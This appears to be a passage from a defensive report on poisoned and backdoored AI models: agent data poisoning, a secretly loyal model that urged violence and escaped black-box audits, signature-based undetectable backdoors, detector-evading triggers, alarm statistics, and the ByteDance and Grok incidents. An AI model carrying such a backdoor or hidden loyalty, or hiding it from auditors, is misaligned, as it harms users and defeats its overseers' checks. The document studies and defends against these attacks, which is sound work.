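A developer looking only at task success would see that the agent had improved greatly. Clean recordings teach the same skills, so the poison didn't cause the improvement, but it didn't prevent it either. The hidden instructions also worked on some agents that had never seen poisoned data, because any agent may fall for a prompt injection. Without poisoned training data, the instructions succeeded 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, so training on poisoned data caused most of the effect on τ-Bench and about half on WebArena.

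An agent can leak data and still finish its task, so task success doesn't fall. When Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor that instead sent the agent to the attacker's website, the attack succeeded 69% of the time and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. An attacker who wants to disrupt a service therefore has a harder time staying hidden than one who wants to steal from its users.

The leak is also part of the agent's behaviour, so an operator who recorded every outgoing request and checked its address against an approved list might see the leak the first time somebody used the trigger. The attacker could respond by using an approved channel, such as the company's own email tool. These experiments are therefore evidence against monitoring task success, but they are much less informative about monitoring the agent's actions.

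### Guardrail models as data screeners

The developer can try to catch the attack earlier by screening the recordings before training. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with four guardrail models, which are language models that flag harmful text. None flagged more than 8% of the malicious examples in the directly poisoned data. The one that flagged the most, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 52% of the clean τ-Bench examples, because customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers.

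In one much better result, a model called AprielGuard flagged 69.3% of the malicious examples and none of the clean ones in the WebArena data from the poisoned environment. The researchers still count this as a failure, because about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would remain, and 225 can be enough for the attack to start working.

That is a fair objection to automatic filtering, but the developer could also treat the flags as a warning. More than 800 flags with no false ones would be hard to ignore. Anyone who read a few of the flagged examples would find the hidden instructions and could then search the rest of the data for the same wording. Even weak filtering may help when the attacker has few more poisoned examples than the attack needs. In the τ-Bench experiment, removing a quarter of the 100 poisoned examples would have left 75, and the attack worked only 1% of the time with 80,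 though an attacker who expects screening can supply more.

For the backdoored base models, the researchers tested a detector called Watch the Weights. It compares the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions in which they changed, and flags a task if the model's internal activity along those directions is unusual. It flagged every malicious task, but also 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all of the harmless WebArena ones, so its perfect detection rate is little evidence that it can tell malicious tasks from harmless ones. The researchers blame the examples they used to define normal activity, which differed from the test tasks. A developer with more representative examples might get a usable detector.

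### A model loyal to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested behavioural audits and data screening on the same attack, which makes the two easier to compare. They trained language models to have a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to advance a particular person's interests, in this case a politician's. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to take extreme action, including violence. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

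The researchers started from three versions of Qwen-2.5, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They generated 60,237 conversations of three types, with no fixed trigger phrase or reply. The first type showed the loyal behaviour. The other two were similar on the surface, but one lacked the extreme views and the other concerned a different politician. In both, the model refused to help.

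All three models learned the behaviour about equally well. On 200 new conversations that met the conditions, they showed it 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time. They showed it at most 2.5% of the time when the extreme views were missing and at most 1% when the politician was someone else. Another language model judged the conversations, and it agreed with human labels on 45 of the 50 checked. All five errors were false alarms, so the true figures are probably a little lower.

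The counterexamples made the loyalty much harder to notice. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model without them, it encouraged extreme action in 22% of the conversations that lacked the extreme views. An attacker who is careless about the training data may therefore produce a model whose loyalty is easier to notice.

To check that ordinary behaviour hadn't changed, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model and the retrained one:

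KL = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

Here P(v) is the probability the original model gives v as the next word or piece of a word, Q(v) is the probability from the retrained model, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Identical models score zero. The three models scored between 0.0019 and 0.0043 on ordinary conversations. If there were only two possible next words, a retrained model that gave one of them a 54.5% chance instead of the original 50% would score about 0.004. There would therefore be very little drift for tests on ordinary traffic to detect.

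### Asking the model what it is hiding

The researchers then audited the models by talking to them, as a customer without access to the weights would have to. In some of their five techniques, they asked directly about hidden loyalties. In others, they wrote the beginning of an incriminating answer for the model to continue, and in one they let the model write both sides of a conversation. They repeated the audit, varying how much the auditor knew beforehand.

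| What the auditors knew | Detection rate, by model and technique |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, plus the politician's name | 0–17% |

Each percentage comes from only 30 answers. A technique with a true detection rate of 9% would still have about a 6% chance of finding nothing in 30 tries. But five techniques found nothing in any of the seven trained models at any of the three levels of knowledge, a total of 3,150 answers. The answers aren't independent, because the researchers reused the same handwritten questions, so a more inventive auditor might do better.

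The researchers also used Petri, a program in which one language model questions another. Its scores hardly separated the loyal models from the untouched originals until the researchers gave it both the politician's identity and the activating condition. Even then, the result was ambiguous. The smallest loyal model showed the behaviour in 40% of the audits, but its untouched original gave similar answers in 70%, because a small model will go along with many extreme prompts.

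Auditors who already suspect somebody can use a better test. They run the same audit with several politicians' names and see whether the model treats one differently. When the auditors knew the full condition, the five conversational techniques got the 7-billion-parameter model to show the behaviour 18% of the time for its own politician and 4–8% of the time for four others. But auditors who knew neither the beneficiary nor the condition would need 400,000 audits to run 20 for each combination of 200 possible beneficiaries and 100 possible conditions.

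### Finding rare poison in the training data

Screening did better than interrogation. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with increasing amounts of harmless text and trained a model on each mixture. The loyalty still activated 55.5% to 64.5% of the time. They gave 100 random conversations from each mixture to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model made by Anthropic, and asked it to rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

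The useful measure is *precision*, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. In the mixture with 12.5% poison, seven conversations received the top rating, and five of them were poisoned. At 6.25% poison, three out of five were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one out of three was. The researchers argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation, and reading three conversations to find one poisoned example takes little time. But a result of one in three is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 6% to 79%.

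The lowest fraction is also far above what other poisoning attacks need. The 250 documents that backdoored a language model made up about 0.00016% of its training text, roughly one part in 20,000 of Lamerton and Roger's lowest share. Their own counts allow a rough estimate of what would happen at lower fractions. Across the three samples, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its top rating to about 40% of the poisoned conversations and 2% of the harmless ones. If those rates stay the same, and π is the poisoned fraction, then

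precision = 0.4π / (0.4π + 0.02(1 − π))

| Poisoned fraction | Precision in the experiment | Precision from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 71% | 74% |
| 6.25% | 60% | 57% |
| 3.125% | 33% | 39% |
| 1% | not tested | 17% |
| 0.1% | not tested | 2% |
| 0.00016% | not tested | 0.003% |

At the lowest fraction, staff would have to read about 31,000 flagged conversations to find a poisoned one, so a single flag would no longer be a good reason to investigate. A stricter screener or a second check could help, but it would have to reduce false alarms enormously.

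However, an attacker may not be able to plant a loyalty like this with so little poison. When the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, the backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000. A more flexible behaviour takes more examples to teach, which gives the screener more to find, though 60,000 would still be only 0.06% of a dataset of 100 million conversations.

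What the poisoned examples look like also matters. A conversation that encourages political violence is alarming, whereas an agent calling a web address looks like ordinary work. This difference may explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 did so much better than most of the guardrail models tested in *Malice in Agentland*, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers can also craft training data that passes on a behaviour without showing it openly.

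### A proof that some backdoors escape every practical test

These experiments do not show whether a better test would have found the backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical test exists for some backdoors. In the proof, the attacker is a company that trains a model for a customer, who receives the finished model and may test it before using it.

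Their first construction uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects a list of file hashes. The attacker trains a sound model f and adds a routine that checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature. For an image filter with two possible answers, the backdoored model g works like this:

- if the input contains a valid signature, g(x) is the opposite of f(x)
- otherwise, g(x) = f(x)

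The attacker has the private key and can slightly alter any picture so that it contains a valid signature. Nobody else can feasibly produce one. If a random picture had a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, a customer who tried a trillion pictures would have about a 3 × 10⁻²⁷ chance of finding one. The two filters therefore have the same accuracy on any test the customer could run.

This proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most internet security depends on, and that the customer has limited computing power. It also assumes that the customer can only submit inputs and read the answers. Someone who could examine the model might notice that part of it checks signatures.

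The second construction withstands inspection of the whole model and its training data, but it applies to much simpler models. In the main example, random Fourier features, the trainer fills the first layer with random numbers and learns only the last layer from the data. The attacker chooses random numbers with a secret pattern and follows the rest of the procedure as normal. The customer could tell these numbers from properly random ones only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

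The theorem shows that a sufficiently capable attacker can build an undetectable backdoor in these settings, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Someone who poisons a few web pages can't add a signature check or choose the model's random numbers, and has to accept whatever backdoor training produces. The second proof doesn't cover deep networks that learn all their layers, which most modern models are. A customer can also remove the opportunity for such an attack, for example by training the model in-house or supplying the random numbers. The theorem also covers only tests run before the attack. Once the attacker submits a signed picture, the filter gives a wrong answer that a person could recognise.

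The first construction is the bigger problem for performance monitoring. The compromised models in the experiments lost a little accuracy, but a model compromised this way loses none at all on any input that an operator is likely to try. An operator who doesn't trust the company that trained a model therefore can't rule out a compromise by testing the model's accuracy, however large the test.

### Reconstructing the trigger

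Defenders who have the model file don't need to wait for the attacker to use the trigger. They can search for it. Suppose the image filter has a backdoor that allows any picture with a small white square. A program looks for the smallest pattern that turns many different banned pictures into "allowed" ones, by minimising

(1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ + pattern), "allowed") + λ × (size of the pattern)

The first part is large when the filter still bans the pictures with the pattern added. The second part penalises large patterns, and λ sets the balance between the two. The program calculates from the model how each pixel affects the answer and adjusts the pattern step by step. Getting pictures past a sound filter usually takes a large pattern that covers most of the picture. If changing a few pixels gets almost every picture through, the filter probably has a backdoor.

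Once the company has reconstructed the trigger, it can also count the filter's errors on pictures that contain it.

The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Research teams entered detectors in contests, where NIST tested them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, calls trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the contests.

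A detector called PICCOLO adapted the search to text, where a program can't change a word in small steps the way it can change a pixel's brightness. PICCOLO instead represents the unknown word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjusts those. In a test on 3,839 language-processing models, about half of them backdoored, it scored about 0.9 on ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5.

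Another detector, ODSCAN, scans models that locate objects in pictures. These are much harder to search because a trigger could make the model mistake any object for any other. Older scanners took about 50 hours per model, while a contest allowed only ten minutes. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds per model and classified 94% of 594 models correctly, while adapted versions of the older scanners averaged 61%.

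BAIT, the winning detector for large language models, searches for the backdoor's reply instead of its trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence will continue it with unusual certainty once it has the first word. BAIT therefore tries each word in the vocabulary as a beginning and checks whether the model keeps completing the same sentence whatever the prompt. It scored 0.98 on 125 language models and a perfect 1.00 in the TrojAI contest. Because BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next words, the team could also test three of OpenAI's closed models.

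The report's summary nevertheless describes large language models as an "unsolved security challenge". The contest models had random sentences as triggers and replies, but a real attacker might use a topic or a conversational situation. BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find in Lamerton and Roger's models, which phrase their encouragement differently each time.

An operator who finds a pattern can't always identify the real trigger from it. In a contest at a machine-learning conference, a tool called FEUD reconstructed triggers as pictures, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. They recognised a clownfish 92% of the time, a strawberry 17% and an apple 3%. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

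### Examining the weights and internal activity

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model. The operator collects many models known to be clean or backdoored and trains a classifier to tell them apart by the statistics of their weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a version that requires no knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the operator has such a reference collection. In large models, the traces of the backdoor are too faint to detect among billions of weights.

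*Linear probes* examine the model's internal activity while it reads an input. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, h. The TrojAI evaluators averaged these lists over inputs that had activated a backdoor and over inputs that hadn't, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction d. They then scored each new input by

score = d · h

which is high when the activity resembles that of the triggered inputs. Across the backdoors in 40 models, the best probe for each had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993. The probes did better (0.998 on average) when the attacker had taught the model to give its reply immediately after the trigger, and worse (0.865) when the reply could come anywhere later.

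However, the evaluators needed examples of the trigger to build these probes, and a company that knows the trigger could search its inputs for it. The experiment shows that probes can detect an active backdoor from the model's internal activity, often from about the fourth layer onwards, but it doesn't show how to find a backdoor that nobody knows about. Lamerton and Roger suggest that probes might detect secret loyalties that they failed to detect by conversing with the models, but they didn't test this.

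In a *semantic backdoor*, the trigger is a natural kind of picture unrelated to the model's task, so there is no added pattern to reconstruct. For example, a model that sorts vehicles might label pictures of a certain flower as "truck". In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) planted such backdoors in image classifiers and found that the backdoored models were as accurate as clean ones. Existing detectors mostly did poorly, and one classified every model trained on a common set of small pictures as clean.

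In the scenario for their own method, a consumer-protection authority orders a model from a training company and chooses the dataset. The authority also trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models using the same recipe. It then measures how differently the ordered model and each clean model respond to a set of test pictures, and takes the median difference as the score. If the score is above a threshold, the authority treats the ordered model as poisoned.

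Berta and colleagues score their method as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. With ordinary training, the best settings scored 0.86 on two datasets, equivalent to judging 26 of 28 models correctly. The score rose to 1.00 in some tests where the authority required adversarial training, which makes models resist small changes to their inputs. The method suits a regulator who can choose the task, but a company that downloads a finished model usually has neither the original data nor the training procedure.

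The access that each method requires largely determines who can use it:

| Method | What the operator needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogation, as by Lamerton and Roger | Permission to talk to the model | Found nothing without the beneficiary's name |
| Search for a fixed reply (BAIT) | Probabilities of the next words; sample prompts | The reply must be a fixed sentence |
| Trigger reconstruction (PICCOLO, ODSCAN) | The model file; some clean examples | The search must allow for the right kind of trigger |
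| Weight analysis | The model file; many reference models | Weak on large models |
| Linear probes | Internal activity; examples of the trigger | The trigger must already be known |
| Comparison with reference models, as by Berta and colleagues | Clean training data, the recipe and 28 trained models | Rarely possible for a downloaded model |

### Results outside the laboratory

Published results for these defences are probably too optimistic. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defending against backdoors. Researchers had tested more than 73% of the defences on the tiny images in MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million larger images. Only about 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to get around it.

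The reviewers then ran nearly 2,800 tests of their own on representative defences, most of which try to block or remove a backdoor instead of just reporting it. On ImageNet-1K, all but one either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy. The exception, Metasift, checks the training data before training begins, so a company that has only the finished model cannot use it. On a smaller dataset, Metasift stopped the backdoor from one well-disguised attack but reduced the model's accuracy to less than 10%.

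Attackers can also design a backdoor to evade the detector. Trigger reconstruction searches for the trigger in small steps, and it relies on each step towards the trigger bringing the model's output a little closer to the attacker's answer. One of the TrojAI teams built an attack called GRASP that trains the model to respond only to a nearly exact trigger, so the output doesn't show when the search is getting close. The backdoor kept working, and detectors of this type missed it.

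The search can also wrongly flag a clean model as backdoored. Clean models often learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and Reese and colleagues call the resulting weaknesses "natural Trojans". The ODSCAN team found small patches that fooled clean models more than half the time, about as often as some of the triggers it reconstructed from backdoored models. So if the search finds a pattern that makes the image filter allow banned pictures, the company has found a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but it can't assume that anyone put it there.

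## What an alarm proves

Most alarms show that something has changed, but staff still have to find out why. For example, a company that finds a weakness in its image filter may not know how the weakness got there.

A fingerprint that no longer matches proves that a file has changed, but a failing disk may have caused the change. Even if an intruder altered the file, the filter may be unaffected, because the company hasn't retrained it since or because changing one picture in a million makes no difference.

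An access-log alert shows that an account opened or changed a file, but not who was using the account or what they wanted. A rise in errors that is too large to be chance shows that the filter is doing worse on the pictures it now gets. The cause could be poisoned data, a faulty server or a new style of cartoon.

Even a drastic change may reveal little about intent. In September 2024 an engineer at a Beijing technology company deleted 89 terabytes of another department's data, including training material and models. The company took 17 hours to notice and stop the deletion. The engineer claimed he had thought the data was useless. No file check could have shown his motive. Prosecutors found it in his messages to an acquaintance, according to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. He had agreed to run the acquaintance's model on the company's computers and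 was clearing space for it.

### Why most alarms may be false

The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Axelsson (2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Let C mean that a model is compromised and A that the alarm goes off. Then

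P(C | A) = P(A | C) × P(C) / [P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C)]

Here P(C) is the base rate, the share of cases that involve an actual compromise. P(A | C) is the detection rate, and P(A | not C) is the false alarm rate.

Suppose a hypothetical company runs 100 models for 50 weeks, and one of those 5,000 model-weeks involves a compromise. Its detector catches 90% of compromises. The table shows how much the false alarm rate affects what an alarm proves.

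| False alarm rate | Expected false alarms in 5,000 model-weeks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.001% | 0.05 | 95% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, even a detector that caught every compromise would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.8% to 2.0%. This is why *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) calls the false alarm rate the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system.

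The base rate matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is for AI models. If one model-week in 50 involved a compromise, about 65% of the alarms from the 1% detector would be real. A detector that would be a nuisance elsewhere can therefore be useful to a company that attackers target constantly.

A file check can reach the bottom row of the table if staff record every legitimate change, so that any other mismatch is suspicious. But it detects only attacks that alter a file on the list. If 30% of compromises do that, the check would miss the other 70%, including every theft. About 86% of its alarms would still be real, so the company might trust the check more than it should.

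Access-log alerts also cover theft, but they produce many false alarms. Engineers can trigger them by working late, moving to new projects or writing scripts that read a whole dataset overnight. O'Reilly recommends recording more detail in the logs and tuning each alert more finely. For example, an alert for large downloads could exclude the training program's scheduled runs.

Erbacher et al. (2022) argue in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false alarms as deeply as correct detections. This matters in practice because staff may ignore or switch off a detector that is usually wrong, as lecture notes from UT Austin point out.

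Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. As a compromise, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes that the operator wait a set time before acting on an alarm. Waiting makes sense when a customer of the image filter looks suspicious, because the next hundred pictures may show whether the customer is attacking it. Waiting is riskier when the alarm is about someone copying the model file, because the theft may be over in a minute.

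### Failed training runs at ByteDance

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Keyu Tian, for sabotaging his colleagues' training runs. Tian admits that he interfered with another intern's programs, but accounts differ on how much he did and for how long.

| Account | Duration | What Tian did |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | June and July 2024 | Wrote and altered code to disrupt a research project |
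| Tian, October 2026 | About ten days | Stopped or froze one intern's programs by hand, about five times |
| Former colleagues, October 2026 | March to July 2024 | Altered shared software and a model, so that two projects kept failing |

ByteDance said the interference didn't affect its official projects, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Tian told his version on a podcast, and says he acted because the other intern had been shutting down colleagues' programs. In 2024 he had reportedly denied any wrongdoing and blamed another intern, according to Marketing-Interactive. The former colleagues published their rebuttal within 13 hours of the podcast, and five vouched for it by name, according to 虎嗅's Chinese news report *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026).

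Only the colleagues describe the investigation in detail, and no court has confirmed their version. Their account begins in March 2024 with LlamaGen, a small image-generation project. Its pictures kept coming out as noise, and the researcher in charge spent weeks checking his settings and the storage system. The trouble stopped when he downloaded a fresh copy of a language model that LlamaGen depended on. Nobody suspected sabotage at the time. The colleagues now say that Tian had corrupted the earlier copy while leaving its usual summary statistics normal. If so, monitoring those statistics could not have revealed the change, but comparing the copy's fingerprint with the published model's might have done so in minutes.

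From April the failures affected Goku, a much larger project to build a video generator. At first its training stopped every day or two, and later it could hardly run for two or three hours. 虎嗅's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which also draws on the statement, describes engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle working in shifts around the clock. They suspected network switches and rounding errors. A machine that failed in the cluster would pass every test when they ran it alone.

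It was reasonable to suspect the equipment. 虎嗅 notes that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once a day for every 2,100 chips. Goku ran on about a hundred machines. If each had eight chips, the same rate would produce an interruption every two or three days, so the early failures were close to what a cluster that no one had tampered with might produce. The later ones came more than 20 times as often as Meta's rate would predict, which was good evidence that something was wrong, though a badly configured cluster can also fail that often.

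On 30 July a team member happened to find that someone had altered PyTorch, the open-source software used for the training, on one of the machines. The team checked who had logged in and found only the machine's owner and Tian, who told his manager that he had wanted to study the code. The next day a colleague found scripts in Tian's personal directory that seemed to match the faults.

The altered software showed that someone had tampered with that machine, and the login record showed that Tian's account had logged in to it. Neither showed that he had made the change, or that the same person had caused the failures since March. The scripts make the connection much stronger if the colleagues describe them accurately. For *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), 凤凰网 checked the public profiles of three witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku project. That is good evidence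 that they were in a position to know what happened, but it doesn't independently confirm their claims. Tian had not publicly answered the new allegations by 15 October 2026.

The court has not settled the dispute either. It ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages, 凤凰网 reported. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in October 2026.

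The team mistook sabotage for faults for about four and a half months according to the colleagues, and for at most two according to ByteDance. Either way, the team noticed the failures quickly, and a changed file finally led it to a person. Finding that file sooner would have required checks on the installed software as well as the team's own code. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an earlier report by Tian's critics, alleges that he made the changes inside software containers that the team's version-control system didn't track. The colleagues also allege that he reset the altered files' modification dates. That would mislead someone looking for recently changed files, but a fingerprint check would still detect the changes.

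They also say that Tian attended the debugging meetings and adjusted his code to what the team planned to do next. Once sabotage is a serious possibility, a company should probably let a few people compare files and read logs without telling everyone who has access.

### A few hours of strange answers from Grok

The public noticed Grok's strange answers within hours of the change to its prompt, which xAI said happened at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the answers stopped within a few hours, but that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining the answers.

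Until then, outsiders could see that Grok's behaviour had changed but could only guess why. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) appeared before xAI had explained the change. Asking Grok didn't help; according to eWeek, it replied that it wasn't programmed to promote such ideas. A chatbot's description of its own instructions is itself an output, so whoever changes the instructions can change the description too.

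xAI traced the answers to the altered prompt and gave the time of the change, but didn't identify the person who made it, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* pointed out. The explanation is plausible, because the answers began and ended abruptly and kept returning to one subject. But it comes from xAI alone, and outsiders haven't seen the records behind it.

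Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI hadn't clarified whether the same change was responsible. A language model can produce false claims without anyone tampering with it, so this answer may have had another cause, even though xAI had just admitted to one unauthorised change and had blamed another for an incident in February.

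The Grok incident is only partly comparable to the ByteDance one, because a system prompt isn't a training asset. The prompt is a short text that anyone at the company can read, and a change to it affects the next answer. Investigators can compare two versions line by line and restore the old one to see whether the problem stops. Poisoned training data may sit among millions of clean examples for months before the company trains on it, and removing it from the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. The Grok incident is therefore good evidence that strange outputs can lead investigators to a recent change in a text they control, but much weaker evidence that the same approach would work quickly for a poisoned dataset.

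### Telling an attack from a fault or drift

A company that keeps an old copy of its filter and some old pictures with known answers can narrow down the cause of a rise in errors. To do this, it runs the old filter on the new pictures and the current filter on the old ones.

| Old filter on new pictures | Current filter on old pictures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More errors than usual | Normal | The pictures have changed, through drift or an input attack |
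| Normal | More errors than usual | The filter or the software that runs it has changed |
| Normal | Normal | The current filter has a weakness that only the new pictures expose, such as a backdoor with its trigger |
| More errors than usual | More errors than usual | Both have changed, or the test itself is faulty |

If the old filter already contained the backdoor, both versions would fail on the new pictures, and the company could mistake the attack for drift.

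If the pictures have changed, the next step is to check who sent them. A new style of cartoon tends to come from many unconnected customers, whereas an attacker may use a few accounts opened in the same week, unless they spread the pictures more widely.

If the filter has changed, the company can load the same model file onto a machine with freshly installed software. If the errors disappear, the cause is probably the old machine or its software. Comparing every installed package with the official version can then distinguish a hardware fault from an altered package, as it eventually did at ByteDance. If the errors remain, the cause is probably the model file or the data used to train it. The company can compare the file's fingerprint with the one it recorded after training and, if they match, check what has changed in the data since the last good version.

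### When two monitors raise an alarm

These checks use one kind of monitoring to explain an alarm from the other. Bayes' rule also shows how much a second signal should change the operator's mind. It is easier to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × P(signal | C) / P(signal | not C)

The invented detector catches 90% of compromises and has a 1% false alarm rate, so its alarm multiplies the odds of a compromise by 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. The odds start at 1 to 4,999 and become about 1 to 56, which is the 1.8% in the earlier table. If an equally reliable alert about unusual writes to the dataset goes off in the same week, and the two signals are independent, the odds rise by another factor of 90 to about 1.6 to 1, or a 62% chance of a compromise. Hugging Face's system relied on the same effect when it combined several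 weak signals into one alarm.

Signals with a shared cause add much less. Suppose half of each monitor's false alarms come from software updates that set off both monitors at once. When the first monitor gives a false alarm, the second now has about a 50% chance of doing so too, instead of 1%. The second alarm multiplies the odds by only

0.9 / 0.5025 ≈ 1.8

and the chance of a compromise rises from 1.8% to just 3.1%. But the company can check whether there was an update. If there wasn't, the main innocent explanation is gone, and the chance jumps to about 87%, assuming that attackers don't time their attacks around updates. Reading a release calendar for five minutes can be worth more than installing a third monitor.

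At ByteDance, an unstable cluster could easily have caused both the crashes and the sudden rises in training error, so each additional crash was not independent evidence of an attack. An altered PyTorch file is more informative because a faulty network switch would not make that change.

A clean result is weak evidence when the monitor would probably have missed the attack. Suppose the performance alarm goes off and the company then finds no altered files. If only 30% of compromises alter a file, finding none multiplies the odds of a compromise by 0.7, which lowers its probability from 1.8% to 1.2%. The company also needs logs that go back far enough. If it deletes them after 30 days, investigators who start in July can't find out who opened a file in March.

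Intrusion monitoring can also guide performance monitoring. Once the company confirms that an intruder altered 200 pictures, it can list every model trained on them and test those models first. Staff can look for something the altered pictures have in common, such as an odd border, and add it to clean pictures to see whether the filter starts making mistakes. They can also train a copy of the filter without the altered pictures and compare it with the current one on the same test set.

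The intrusion makes the test results far more meaningful because it changes the base rate. Suppose the company now thinks there is a 50% chance that the filter is compromised. The detector's alarms, which were real only 1.8% of the time before, would now be real about 99% of the time. If the detector raised no alarm, the chance of a compromise would fall to about 9%, and the company would still have to decide whether that was low enough to keep the filter running.

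A theft leaves the filter unchanged, but the company can still prepare altered pictures using its own copy of the stolen model, as the thief might, and see which kinds get through. It can then search the query record for similar pictures from the date of the theft onward. A match would be stronger evidence of an attack than the same picture would be without a known theft, though it might still come from a customer who had only brightened a holiday photograph.

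## Retraining, rollback and shutdown after a confirmed compromise

Once investigators confirm that someone altered or copied an asset, the company has to decide what to do with every model that depends on it. Comiter recommends that operators make most of these decisions in advance by working out which attacks are most likely and writing a response plan for each. For example, a social network whose users already post extremist videos should expect people to try to fool its filters and plan for staff to review content when an attack succeeds.

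For military systems, Comiter's priority is to detect a compromise early and replace or retrain the system immediately. For altered road signs, the plan is to send police officers, as a city does when a traffic light breaks. They would have to arrive sooner than they do for a broken light, because a driverless car may run a stop sign it can't recognise before the passenger can react. They would also need training to recognise that apparent graffiti may be an attack.

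Operators can replace a compromised model immediately only if a sound replacement exists. Immediate retraining requires clean data, and in the first few hours nobody may know whether the data is clean. A useful plan therefore specifies which earlier version to load, where it is stored, and who can order the switch.

### One dataset, three models

Comiter also wants operators to map which systems share datasets, models and tools. The map should be ready before an attack, so that operators can immediately see which other systems are at risk.

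Suppose the company with the image filter also uses its million pictures to train a video filter and a model that checks advertisements. An intruder gains access to the dataset on 10 May.

| Model | Last trained | If the intruder altered pictures | If the intruder copied the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filter | 2 April | Unaffected | Exposed |
| Video filter | 20 May | Suspect | Exposed |
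| Advertisement checker | 12 June | Suspect | Exposed |

Tampering with the pictures can only affect models that the company trained afterwards, so the image filter, which it trained earlier, can stay in use. Without the training dates, the company might switch the filter off needlessly. Theft of the pictures exposes all three models, because a thief can use the pictures to train a surrogate of any of them.

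The map should also show which models the company built from other models. If the company had made a fourth model by further training the video filter, that model would be suspect even if the extra data was clean.

### From isolation to redeployment

After confirming the tampering, the company first isolates the dataset. It blocks all changes, cancels scheduled training runs and replaces any passwords and keys the intruder could have used. Hugging Face replaced credentials and rebuilt servers after its intrusion. The company then copies the altered pictures, the suspect models and the logs to separate storage. It doesn't delete the altered pictures straight away because investigators may need them to find the rest.

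The next task is to date the change. If the company checks its file fingerprints every night, it knows the date to within a day. If it checks them only before training the image and video filters, the last good check was on 2 April and the first bad one was on 20 May, a window of 48 days. At 5,000 new pictures a day, the company would then have to examine 240,000 pictures closely instead of 5,000.

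The company then restores a verified snapshot of the data and checks it against the signed list of fingerprints. It can redeploy earlier versions of the two suspect models within minutes if it trained those versions before the window began. They will probably make more mistakes on recent pictures, but the company can measure the increase.

Meanwhile it retrains both models on the snapshot, starting from scratch or from a model that predates the tampering. Before switching over, it runs the usual pre-release tests on each new version and checks for any backdoor the altered pictures might have introduced. These steps won't help for long if the intruder can get back in the same way.

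### Finding the rest of the poison

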